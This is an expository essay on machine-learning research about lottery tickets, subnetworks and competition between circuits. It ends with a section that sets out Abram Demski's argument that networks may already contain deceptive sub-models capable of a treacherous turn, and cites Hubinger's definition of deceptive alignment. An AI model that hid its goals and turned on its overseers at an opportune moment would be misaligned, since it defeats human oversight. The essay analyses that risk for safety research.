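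But the paths aren't separate computations. Suppose f₂(u) = max(0, u − 1), and x and f₁(x) are both 1. The second block receives their sum, 2, and outputs 1. It would output 0 if it received either signal alone. Its output depends on the signals arriving together, so one can't assign a share of it to each path.

The deletion experiment also doesn't test whether a single path can classify images alone. A network can tolerate losing any one part even if none of its parts can do the whole task. Suppose ten blocks each add 0.6 to the score for "cat", and "dog" scores 0. The full network gives "cat" a probability of 99.8%, and removing one block only lowers that to 99.6%, but a single block alone gives 65%.

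### Language models that compensate

Language models also add each layer's output to a running total, and they can tolerate the loss of a layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers, which move information between words, from a language model. A later layer often changed its output, which made up for part of the loss. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, so this redundancy doesn't depend on random masks. The result also casts some doubt on Liu, Bauer and Manning's guess that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact.

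Compensation is evidence against the ensemble interpretation. Removing a member from an ensemble changes the average but not the other members' answers. Here the later layer responds to the earlier one's output, so the two are steps in one computation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several families of models when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the running total before the model computes its probabilities. Removing one contribution can change the scale and so enlarge the remaining ones, without any backup mechanism.

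### Specialists near a pretrained model

Another way to look for hidden predictors is to change the weights slightly instead of removing parts. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to the weights of pretrained language models and tested 500 variants on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. Some variants did better than the original on a given task, but a variant that ranked high on one task tended to rank lower on others. Combining the best variants for a task by vote improved results further.

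This seems to differ from Fort and colleagues' experiments, where random steps away from a trained image classifier gave networks that mostly agreed with it. Large pretrained models may have more varied neighbours. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 variants per model and found specialists in school-level mathematics in 12 of 18 models. It found none in any model for the three behaviours that only a narrow region of weight settings produces. On this account, random changes produce a specialist when the region of nearby weight settings that gives the behaviour is wide enough to hit by chance.

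The gains may not come from specialists, however. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the weights unchanged and gave each member its own fixed random bias on the model's output scores, then used the same selection and voting. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% from changing the weights. So selection and voting can produce gains of this size even when every member has the same weights. The result doesn't rule out useful specialists near the original weights.

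Even if they do, each specialist is a complete copy of the network with slightly different weights, and the original model doesn't run any of them. To get their average, someone has to make the copies, test them, and combine the answers of the best ones.

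## What does the lottery-ticket finding show?

A network trained in the ordinary way, with one loss on its final output, might still contain a smaller complete model that nobody designed. The best-known evidence comes from pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network. Pruning can remove over 90% of the weights without reducing accuracy. But when engineers gave the remaining sparse network new random weights and trained it from scratch, it usually did worse than the full network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that the sparse network can train just as well as the full one if its weights are reset to their original starting values.

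### How to find a ticket

Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, works like this:

1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically 20%, choosing the ones closest to zero. The mask records which weights are left.
4. Reset each surviving weight to its value in the copy.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is as small as you want.

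If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, about 51% are left after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. Every round is a full training run, so the search takes a lot of compute.

Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask leaves a subnetwork with far fewer weights that, trained alone from the same starting weights, reaches its lowest held-out loss at step j′ ≤ j with test accuracy a′ ≥ a. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

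They first tested this on a network with 266,000 weights that classifies MNIST digits. With 21% of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest held-out loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was 0.3 percentage points more accurate. Its accuracy fell back to the full network's only when 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, were left.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. These networks became less accurate than the full network when 21% of the weights were left, while the tickets did so only at 2.9%. So the starting values matter as well as the pattern of connections.

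The gains were larger for three small image networks on CIFAR-10. The best tickets reached their lowest held-out loss 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. Frankle and Carbin found that the surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started out close to their final values.

Frankle and Carbin also tried the procedure on networks trained with 50% dropout. Dropout raised the accuracy of the unpruned networks by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and pruning then added up to 4.7 more. The two methods work well together, but that isn't evidence that dropout trains tickets. Dropout keeps about half of the units, chosen at random, while a ticket keeps a few percent of the individual weights, chosen after training.

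### Larger networks need a head start

The procedure had trouble with bigger networks from the beginning. On two deeper designs, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. To find any, they had to lower the rate or raise it gradually from zero.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, confirmed that this is a general problem. The table gives test accuracies with standard training settings, for networks pruned about as far as any version of the researchers' procedure allowed without losing accuracy:

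| Network and data | Full network | Ticket reset to its starting weights | Same mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

On MNIST, the ticket matches the full network and beats both controls. On the larger problems, it loses 2.4 to 2.8 points and does no better than the same mask with fresh random weights.

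To find out why, the researchers measured how much the result of training depends on chance. They made two copies of a network at some step k of training. Each copy finished training with the examples in a different random order and different random distortions of the images. The researchers then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error stayed flat, the two copies had ended up in the same basin, and the researchers called the network stable at step k.

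Of the full networks, only the small MNIST network was stable from its starting weights. For the others, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. But all of them became stable early in training, a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 after 3% of training and ResNet-50 on ImageNet after 20%.

Pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. The researchers therefore reset the surviving weights to their values from a little way into training, rather than to their starting values. For ResNet-50, resetting to a point 5.5% of the way through training made the subnetwork stable and let it match the full network. The same worked at 1.6% for VGG-16 and 0.8% for the 20-layer network. Subnetworks with random masks, or with good masks but fresh weights, failed at every reset point the researchers tried.

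Because these weights are no longer a random draw, Frankle and colleagues called the subnetworks "matching" rather than "winning" tickets, though "winning ticket" has stuck. In larger networks, this procedure finds a trainable subnetwork only after the full network has begun to learn. It also requires training the full network to the end, because step 3 picks the weights by their final size.

*Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a later variant, learning rate rewinding, which keeps the surviving weights at their trained values and restarts only the schedule of step sizes. This can produce a good sparse network, but the network's success isn't due to lucky initial weights.

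### A mask without training

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) then tested whether a ticket needs any training of its own. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, they took masks from trained networks and applied them to the same networks' untrained starting weights. A network with random weights gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, the rate for guessing among ten labels. With the mask from ordinary pruning, the untrained network got nearly 40%.

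They improved on this by keeping only weights that were large after training and had the same sign as at the start, which raised accuracy to about 80%. Next they trained the mask itself, learning a probability of keeping each weight while the weights stayed frozen at their random values. This is like learning a separate dropout rate for every weight. The best version reached 98.0% on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10 the best masked network got 76.5% and the trained one 78.3%.

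Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet with a method that gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training raises a weight's score if its contribution pushes the next unit in a direction that would lower the loss, and reduces the score otherwise. A deleted weight can therefore come back, but its value never changes.

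The mask kept 30% of the random weights in Wide ResNet-50, a network with 69 million weights. The resulting subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network with about as many weights as the subnetwork. Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when its weights are trained, so the mask was not a full substitute for training. Results improved as the random network got larger.

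Ramanujan et al. (2020) conjectured that any large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network with the same number of weights as the subnetwork. People now call this conjecture the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. The informal argument is that each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good network. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that none of them is good is about (1 − q)^S, which goes to zero as S grows.

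The effect also appears in translation models. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built one from a single layer of random weights. They applied different masks to that layer and used the results as the successive layers of a deeper model. With pretrained word representations, the best versions reached 98% and 92% of the translation scores of two trained models.

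### Choosing a mask is training

Choosing the mask helps create the working model, rather than only uncovering one that the random network already contained. Similarly, someone can produce any sentence from a long enough page of random letters by crossing letters out, but the sentence comes from their choice of which letters to keep.

Masks can carry a lot of information. Specifying which 30% of Wide ResNet-50's weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes, and the training images determine the choice. Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy was worst when they kept nearly all or nearly none of the weights, and best when they kept 30% to 70%, where the number of possible masks is greatest.

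A mask also changes what each unit computes. Suppose a unit receives four inputs with random weights of 0.9, −1.1, 1.0 and −0.8. Keeping only the first and third connections makes it approximately add two inputs. Keeping only the first and second makes it approximately subtract one input from another. The full unit does neither, so no unit was doing this addition in the random network before someone chose the mask. The translation model shows this clearly, because it used the same random weights for different layers by applying different masks.

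Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary pruning works partly in the same way. Suppose one weight starts at 0.3 and ends training at 0.02, while another starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.9. Pruning sets the first weight to 0, and resetting returns the second to 0.3. The first is now much closer to its trained value than it was at the start, and the second is no further away, so pruning and resetting together move the network part of the way towards its trained state.

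"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" (Zhou et al., 2019) tested whether it matters that deleted weights are set to zero, by freezing them at their starting values instead. The networks usually did significantly worse, except when very few weights were left. The next experiment set a deleted weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero in training, and froze the rest at their starting values. This worked as well as ordinary pruning, or better when most of the weights were deleted. Zeroing the weights that had moved away from zero, and freezing the others at their starting values, was worse than choosing at random which ones to zero.

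Zhou and colleagues' other main finding was that tickets trained about as well as before when the surviving weights got new random sizes but kept their original signs. Even setting every surviving weight in a layer to the same size worked, as long as the signs were right. Frankle and Carbin's control had changed the signs along with the sizes. A ticket on these small networks therefore depends less on luck than the phrase "lucky starting weights" suggests, because many starting values work if they have the right signs.

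### A tested hypothesis and an untested conjecture

Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that trainable sparse subnetworks exist. They also proposed, as what they called an untested conjecture, that training "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks and are therefore more likely to include a good one.

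The conjecture matters more here because it describes what happens inside the full network. If it is right, training selects among many small models that are present from the beginning. People have read it this way, as in a 2021 online post that took the hypothesis to mean that a neural network is an ensemble of a huge number of sparse subnetworks.

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, collected more than 30 such statements from papers, lectures and websites. They reject the conjecture but accept the hypothesis, which later work has confirmed in many settings, provided the weights may come from early in training. They also object to the name "strong lottery ticket hypothesis" because it encourages people to think that success depends on structure already in the random network. Mathematicians have proved versions of the strong hypothesis,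 but in practice finding the mask takes another large optimisation.

Martinelli and colleagues tested three claims that would be true if subnetworks were like lottery tickets. One winning ticket would be enough to win, whatever other tickets you held. Each ticket would win or lose independently of the others. The chance of winning would rise very quickly as a network got wider, because the number of subnetworks does.

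### A winning ticket can lose

The researchers first used a problem where success is unambiguous. A small teacher network with two inputs and four hidden units generated the data, and they trained other networks with four hidden units to imitate it exactly. Seven of 100 random starts succeeded, and the researchers treated those seven sets of starting weights as winning tickets.

Then they put each ticket into a larger network, giving the first four hidden units the ticket's starting weights and the extra units random ones. They repeated this 30 times for each ticket. With a single extra unit, only about 65% of the runs succeeded. If containing a winning ticket were enough, every run would have succeeded.

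The larger network can always copy the teacher by using the ticket's solution and setting the extra unit's contribution to zero, but training doesn't necessarily find that solution. The extra unit changes the network's output and therefore the error, which determines how every weight moves. So the four original units no longer follow the path that led them to the solution when they trained alone.

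A network with four hidden units is far from a practical one, so the researchers ran a second test on tickets for CIFAR-10. They restored a random selection of the pruned connections, chose starting values for them that would push the ticket's first training step as far as possible in the wrong direction, and then trained as normal. The restored connections reduced accuracy at almost all levels of pruning, even though they were designed to interfere only with the first step. At the most extreme levels accuracy went up, probably because such tiny networks benefit from any extra weights.

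When the restored connections got ordinary random values, the networks did about as well as the tickets alone, and sometimes better. Martinelli and colleagues point out that one counterexample refutes the claim that a ticket always wins, but the random version, where the tickets still did well, is much closer to ordinary training. So the CIFAR-10 result shows that a ticket's success depends on the connections around it. It doesn't show how often those connections make a ticket fail in networks of practical size.

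### Failures fall too slowly

The third test compares the success of wider networks with what a lottery would predict. A network with m hidden units contains as many four-unit subnetworks as there are ways of choosing four units out of m. If a four-unit network fails with probability p, and the subnetworks succeed or fail independently, then the chance that all N of them fail is p^N. Suppose p is 90%:

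| Hidden units | Four-unit subnetworks | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 15 | 21% |
| 7 | 35 | 2.5% |

This counts only subnetworks made of whole units. If we count every way to choose the right number of individual connections, the five-unit network already has 455 subnetworks, and the predicted failure rate is practically zero.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven. Failures became rarer as the networks got wider, but far more slowly than either way of counting predicts.

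The main reason is that subnetworks overlap. Any two four-unit subnetworks of a five-unit network share at least three units, with the same weights, so they can't count as separate attempts. Subnetworks that share no units aren't independent either, because their outputs are summed and they learn from the same error. The informal argument for the strong hypothesis also multiplies probabilities as though subnetworks were independent, but the proofs of the strong hypothesis don't depend on that assumption.

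Martinelli and colleagues think the lottery metaphor could be kept in a looser form, but only with a new definition of a ticket. For example, if only subnetworks with no units in common count as tickets, the predicted failure rate falls a little more slowly than the measured one. If each unit is a ticket and the network needs four winners, the predicted rate falls a little faster than the measured one.

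### Other explanations of why width helps

They propose instead that extra units help training escape local minima, which are settings of the weights where every small change raises the loss, even though much better settings exist elsewhere. If one unit in a stuck network is split into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, the network's output stays the same. For example, a weight of 2 could become 1.2 and 0.8. But the two copies can now change separately and detect different things, which the single unit couldn't do, and some of those changes lower the loss. The local minimum has become a saddle point, where the loss goes up in some directions and down in others.

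Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved in 2000 that this happens in networks with one hidden layer, and later work extended the result to deeper ones. Martinelli and colleagues call the new downward directions "escape dimensions". In one of their examples, a three-unit network got stuck while being trained to match a four-unit teacher. When they split one unit before training, the loss slowed down at about the same level, but then the two copies separated and the network found the teacher's weights. Escaping doesn't always lead to the best solution. In a second example, a stuck four-unit network escaped after the split but got stuck again at a lower loss.

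On this account, training moves all the weights together rather than choosing among small models, and wider networks have fewer traps where it can get stuck. A winning ticket is then a starting point for a narrow network that happens to lie in one of the few good basins. People find it by first training a wide network, where good solutions are easier to reach. The explanation covers only whether training succeeds, not whether a network will do well on new data, and the detailed evidence in the paper comes from very small networks.

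Pinson (2026) gives a rival account that still involves some competition, which Martinelli and colleagues describe as a race between single units. Each unit moves towards a useful feature, and the first one to learn it gets larger outgoing weights, after which the loss falls. The analysis assumes that the starting weights are very small and that each unit responds to the same training examples throughout the period in question. Even if the race is a good description, the competitors are single features, which can't do the whole task alone.

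### Tickets relearn the same solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that different tickets from the same trained network don't each lead to their own solution. Sparse networks usually train badly because the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, are weak at the start of training. Tickets don't strengthen these gradients. They succeed because they relearn the solution that the pruning came from, and as a result they don't learn new ones.

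The other evidence also ties the ticket to one solution. The mask comes from the end of the full network's training, and resetting the weights leaves many of them close to the values that training moved them toward. In larger networks, the weights also have to be reset to a point from which the subnetwork's training always ends in the same basin.

It also makes tickets from one network a poorer source of variety for an ensemble than networks trained from separate random starts. The varied tickets in the previous section came from several different prunings of one model.

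### Tickets and the three conditions

An average over sub-models needs parts that give complete answers, a voting weight for each part, and an output that combines the answers.

A ticket classifies well only after it has been trained alone. This second training run, without the other weights, produces a new network. At its original starting weights, a ticket can do better than guessing, but it is far less accurate than a trained network unless someone has chosen the mask to make it perform without training. Pruning experiments don't establish that the same connections do the whole task by themselves inside the trained full network. That is a problem for any argument that goes from tickets to a deceptive subnetwork already at work inside a model.

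A mask records only whether each connection is in or out. Neither the procedure nor the full network's training assigns a ticket as a whole any number that could serve as its voting weight.

Frankle and Carbin ran the full network and the ticket separately and compared their accuracies, without combining tickets. To treat the full network's output as an average of tickets, one would have to specify the tickets and check that their outputs average to it. The usual procedure wouldn't supply a suitable set, because each round prunes the network left by the previous round. The ticket with 21% of the weights therefore lies entirely inside the ticket with 51%, and the one with 3.5% lies inside both.

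## Do the subnetworks of a trained network compete, or do they share parts?

A lottery ticket does its task only after being trained alone. Deleting parts of a trained network and running the rest without further training gives more direct evidence about what the parts can already do.

On one account, which resembles the lottery conjecture, a network holds several solutions to its task, each in its own group of units, and ends up relying on one of them. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) draw two predictions from this account. First, the subnetworks that hold the different solutions should share no parts. Second, when the network starts to do well on new inputs, the smallest subnetwork that matches its performance should shrink, because the network switches from a large solution that doesn't generalise to a small one that does.

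### A small subnetwork takes over

The best evidence for competition comes from small arithmetic tasks. A network can fit its training examples perfectly while doing no better than guessing on new ones, and then, after much more training, suddenly get the new ones right. Researchers call this grokking.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied this question in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply. To find the subnetwork that controlled its predictions, the researchers ranked the hidden units by the size of their incoming weights, then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked units that gave the same answers as the full network on every input in a chosen set.

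The number of units in the subnetwork fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalise. In five runs the final subnetwork had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so a network can solve the task with one unit per combination. The researchers also constructed a solution with six units, and they suspect that training finds variants of these two. A solution with four units exists, but none of the runs found it.

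The units of the final subnetwork had weights about the same size as the other units' weights until shortly before the change. Then their weights grew rapidly, while most of the other units' weights shrank towards zero.

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is the sum of the units' contributions, so it can be split exactly into the contributions of a large group of units and a small one. Suppose the network's answer is the sign of its output, and the right answer for a new input is 1. If the large group contributes −2 and the small group 0.5, the total is −1.5 and the answer is wrong. If training then shrinks the large group's contribution to −0.2 and increases the small group's to 5, the total is 4.8 and the answer is right. The size of a group's contribution therefore acts as its voting weight.

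One subnetwork therefore takes over from another, largely separate one. But the small subnetwork was mostly inactive while the network was memorising, and it couldn't reproduce the full network's answers until it took over. The general solution seems to have formed late, so training did not select between two finished solutions. After the takeover, the small subnetwork determines almost all of the output, so there is little to average across subnetworks.

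The earlier solution isn't pure memorisation either. Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks, built like language models, on addition and division with a limited set of numbers. Before grokking, the division network got almost no new problems right, while the addition network solved about as many as one can solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer in the training examples.

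### Rival frequencies in modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 makes 11. Networks that learn it usually place the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number t sits at an angle of 2πkt/59, so different frequencies put different numbers next to each other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises how such a network scores a candidate answer c for the sum a + b:

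score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the number of hours on the clock and the sum runs over the frequencies that the network uses. Every term is largest at the right answer, but a single frequency barely separates it from its neighbours. With 59 hours and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.994. At k = 17 the same neighbour scores −0.24, so adding this frequency separates the two clearly.

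A clock with 59 hours has 29 distinct frequencies, and random starting weights contain a little of each. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that only three to five survive training. Frequencies that started stronger survived more often, and when they made one much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time. Weight decay drives the competition. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise.

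The network needs several of the surviving frequencies together, though. When the researchers kept only one, the network couldn't do the task. With two, the loss was still high, and it came close to zero only with three. The researchers also fitted equations to how the frequencies grew and shrank, and found that some pairs competed while others helped each other.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found competition at an even smaller scale, inside single units. Their network had 512 hidden units and learned addition on a 23-hour clock, which has 11 frequencies. Each unit's weights started as a random mix of all 11 frequencies and ended with only one. The frequency that wins in a unit tends to start out strong, with its incoming and outgoing weights already well aligned. They prove this for a simplified network with very small starting weights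 and call it a "lottery ticket mechanism".

They describe the units as then reaching an answer by majority voting. Each unit's contribution is noisy, but most of the noise cancels across many units. In their idealised version, the right answer to 3 + 5, which is 8, scores 10.5 in arbitrary units. The doubles of 3 and 5, which are 6 and 10, score 4.75 each, and all other numbers score −1.

The votes here come from individual hidden units, which are not models. Each unit has a fixed list of outgoing weights, one for each possible answer, and the input only sets the number that multiplies the whole list. In these networks that number is never negative, so a unit running alone would score the same answer highest for every sum. It therefore fails the first condition for averaging over sub-models, as the curved-edge detector did.

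In modular addition, then, each competing component is only part of a solution, and the network needs several of them at once. Researchers can identify these components only because the experiments use very small networks and a task whose solution mathematicians can write down.

### Twelve subnetworks from one language model

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the competition account on a more realistic task. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same task that had given very different results on the HANS test set across 100 BERT runs with different seeds. As in grokking, the model's out-of-domain accuracy began to rise long after its in-domain accuracy had levelled off.

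They then searched for subnetworks as follows:

1. Give each of BERT's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers (the layers between the attention layers) one entry in a mask.
2. When the mask removes a part, replace its output with its average output on the training data, instead of zero.
3. Freeze the model's weights and adjust only the mask, so that the remaining parts reproduce the full model's predictions as closely as possible at a chosen size.
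4. Repeat with 12 random seeds.

The search never removed a feed-forward layer, so the subnetworks differ only in their attention heads.

With half of the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3% of the full model's in-domain accuracy, but they differed widely out-of-domain. One HANS test uses sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the actor ran. The subnetworks' accuracy on this test ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The one that scored 50.2% got only 19.5% on sentences with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% on the "if" sentences and 41.4% on the swapped ones. The full model scored 33.0% and 86.7%, respectively.

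With 70% of the parts removed, nearly all the subnetworks failed on almost every out-of-domain test, though they were still 74–76% accurate in-domain. The remaining parts computed something close to the shared-words shortcut that HANS is designed to detect.

So one trained network contains many subnetworks that agree in-domain and differ out-of-domain. The subnetworks turned out not to be separate, although one would expect this pattern if the network held several separate solutions.

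### The shared heads

Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including the ones that relied on shortcuts. If the 12 smallest subnetworks had been random selections of heads, they would have had 0.00008 heads in common on average. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because every subnetwork was selected to imitate the same model, so any head the model needs for basic reading would appear each time. The other two results are harder to reconcile with competition.

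At different points in training, the researchers measured the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy was within 3% of the full model's. This size hardly changed for in-domain accuracy, but for out-of-domain accuracy it increased sharply as the model began to generalise, whereas the controlling subnetwork in the parity network had shrunk. The nine heads were also already present in the subnetworks from just before the model began to generalise. The increase in size doesn't settle the question by itself, because a competition between separate subnetworks could also end with a larger one if the general solution needed more parts.

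The other result comes from removing heads from the full model. If the nine heads belonged to a shortcut solution that competed with a general one, removing them should help the model on the sentences where the shortcut fails. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Removed from the full model | In-domain | Subject and object swapped | Misleading preposition | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
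| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 |
| Head 10 in layer 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 |
| Three of the nine, all in layers 2 to 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 |

Removing a single shared head from layer 4 roughly halved accuracy on swapped sentences and barely affected in-domain accuracy. Removing three shared heads left the model almost always wrong on swapped sentences. The largest effects are the opposite of what the competition account predicts, but a few of the nine shared heads fit it. For example, removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" sentences by eight points.

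Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the nine heads are a "heuristic core". Four of them attend to words that appear in both sentences. Alone, this information supports only the shortcut of counting shared words, but later heads seem to use it to compare the roles of those words. For example, a model has to find "doctor" in both sentences before it can check whether the doctor is the subject in both. On this account, the model learns to generalise by adding heads that build on the shortcut's heads, so removing the shortcut would not make it more robust.

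BERT showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were also among the earlier nine. RoBERTa, a related model, had 11 shared heads, and removing them had smaller but consistent effects.

The results for GPT-2 were less clear. Removing some of its shared heads raised accuracy on the "if" sentences by up to 10 points, and removing others lowered it by up to 13. Subnetworks with more parts removed did better on these sentences on average (34% against 27%) and worse on sentences where the answer really was "follows". The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for recognising when a sentence doesn't follow. They warn that models with seven billion parameters or more may generalise differently, and current language models are much larger than any they tested.

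Shared parts matter more than the number of subnetworks in deciding whether a network averages over them. The general solution depends on the output of the shortcut's heads, just as later layers depend on earlier ones in the Hydra effect. The general solution and the shortcut therefore don't give independent answers that the model could average.

### Colour and shape in different units

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report evidence for separate subnetworks in an image task. They coloured MNIST digits red or green and trained a network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the right label in 90% of the images, making it a useful but unreliable shortcut. The network learned the colour early in training and the digit later.

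The researchers then froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer for each of two tasks, recognising the digit group and the colour. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to push most weights to exactly zero. Only four of the 32 units feeding the last layer kept a role, three in the digit task and one in the colour task. The researchers take this as confirmation that different subnetworks handle different features.

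The experiment is small, and its method favours this result. Suppose two units respond to colour in the same way, one with a strength of 1 and the other with 0.9. The penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the stronger unit, so the weaker one gets a weight of zero even though it carries the same information. The test therefore identifies units from which one can read off the colour, but gives little evidence of how many other units respond to it. It also does not show that the original classifier used the colour unit, because the researchers replaced its last layer. One could check this by removing the unit from the original network and measuring whether the network then relies less on colour.

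The test also covers only the last hidden layer. The digit units and the colour unit could depend on the same units in earlier layers, as BERT's shortcut and its grammar depend on the same early heads. Colour and shape are also easy to separate, since a network can recognise a 7 without knowing that it is red. Checking who visited whom, however, requires finding the words first. Separate parts may be common when features are independent and rare when one feature builds on another.

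The paper's theory doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it assumes that core units and shortcut units form two disjoint sets. From this, it predicts that computing each training step from the whole training set strengthens the shortcut subnetwork, while computing it from small random batches strengthens the core one. In a matching experiment, the network trained on the whole set still responded mainly to colour at the end, while the one trained on batches of 128 images responded mainly to the digit group. So the training method can affect which feature the network relies on, whether or not the two features occupy separate units.

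### What a mask search can create

Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads instead of single weights because a search that can delete any weight has so much freedom that it can produce a behaviour the full network never had.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for transformers. The target can be any transformer whose weights aren't too large. A second transformer has random weights, four times as many layers, and somewhat wider layers. If it is wide enough, then with high probability one can delete single weights from it so that the rest approximates the target as closely as one likes. A random network that can neither translate French nor play chess would therefore "contain" subnetworks that can do each. The proof uses a slightly modified transformer design and shows only that a suitable mask exists, but the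 masks that Ramanujan and colleagues found in random image networks show that a practical search can succeed too.

The theorem also implies that, for two targets that compute different functions, one can choose the two masks so that the pruned networks are identical in any one weight matrix. Someone who inspects only that matrix therefore can't tell which of the two functions the pruned network computes.

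A search has more freedom when it can choose from more masks. Bhaskar and colleagues' masks have 156 entries, so each can carry at most 156 bits, or about 20 bytes, compared with 7.6 megabytes for the mask on the random Wide ResNet-50. Twenty bytes allow about 10⁴⁷ different subnetworks but leave very little room to add a new skill. The search can also change the balance between skills that the model already has. This is probably how one subnetwork came to behave differently from the full model, scoring 50.2% on the "if" sentences when the full model scored 33.0%. Merrill and colleagues' method is much safer still, because it ranks the units once and chooses only how many to keep, so it can pick from at most 1,000 subnetworks for a given network.

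Attention patterns also need to be interpreted with caution. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets. Among networks with at least 97% accuracy, those trained from different random starting weights had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random patterns do. Even a network that attended equally to everything could solve the task. So the finding that four of the nine BERT heads attend to repeated words is weaker evidence about their role than the effect of removing them.

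Finding a subnetwork that behaves in a certain way therefore doesn't prove that it was operating inside the full network. One control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If that search finds an equally good subnetwork, the behaviour came from the mask. Another check is to remove the subnetwork's parts from the full network and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. This check supports the view that BERT's heads are parts the model needs, but not that the shortcut subnetwork is a separate voter. Removing an independent vote for the wrong answer should have made the model better on swapped sentences, but removing the subnetwork's three early heads made the model almost always wrong.

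## Could sub-models inside one network have different goals?

A search over masks can produce a subnetwork that behaves in almost any way, so it is easy to overstate what a network "contains". Abram Demski's worry about deception depends on what that word means, because he argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that, on some versions of the lottery ticket idea, a network already contains deceptive sub-models before training.

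Demski used "deceptive" loosely. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, reserves the term for a system that has an objective different from the training objective and extending over many rounds of training, understands that it is in training, and cooperates to preserve its objective. Demski's argument requires only a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned until its behaviour changes at an opportune moment.

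### Demski's argument

The argument compares two training programmes:

1. T is the training that actually takes place.
2. T′ is a programme that a clever engineer could design. It gives the network nearly or exactly the same behaviour as T on T's examples, and harmful behaviour on some other examples.
3. On some versions of the lottery ticket idea, the ticket that lets T′ succeed is already in the network when training on T begins.
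4. Training on T could easily find that ticket too. The ticket does well on all of T's examples, so nothing in T counts against it.

If all of this holds, a network that trains only on T has a good chance of behaving as if it had trained on T′.

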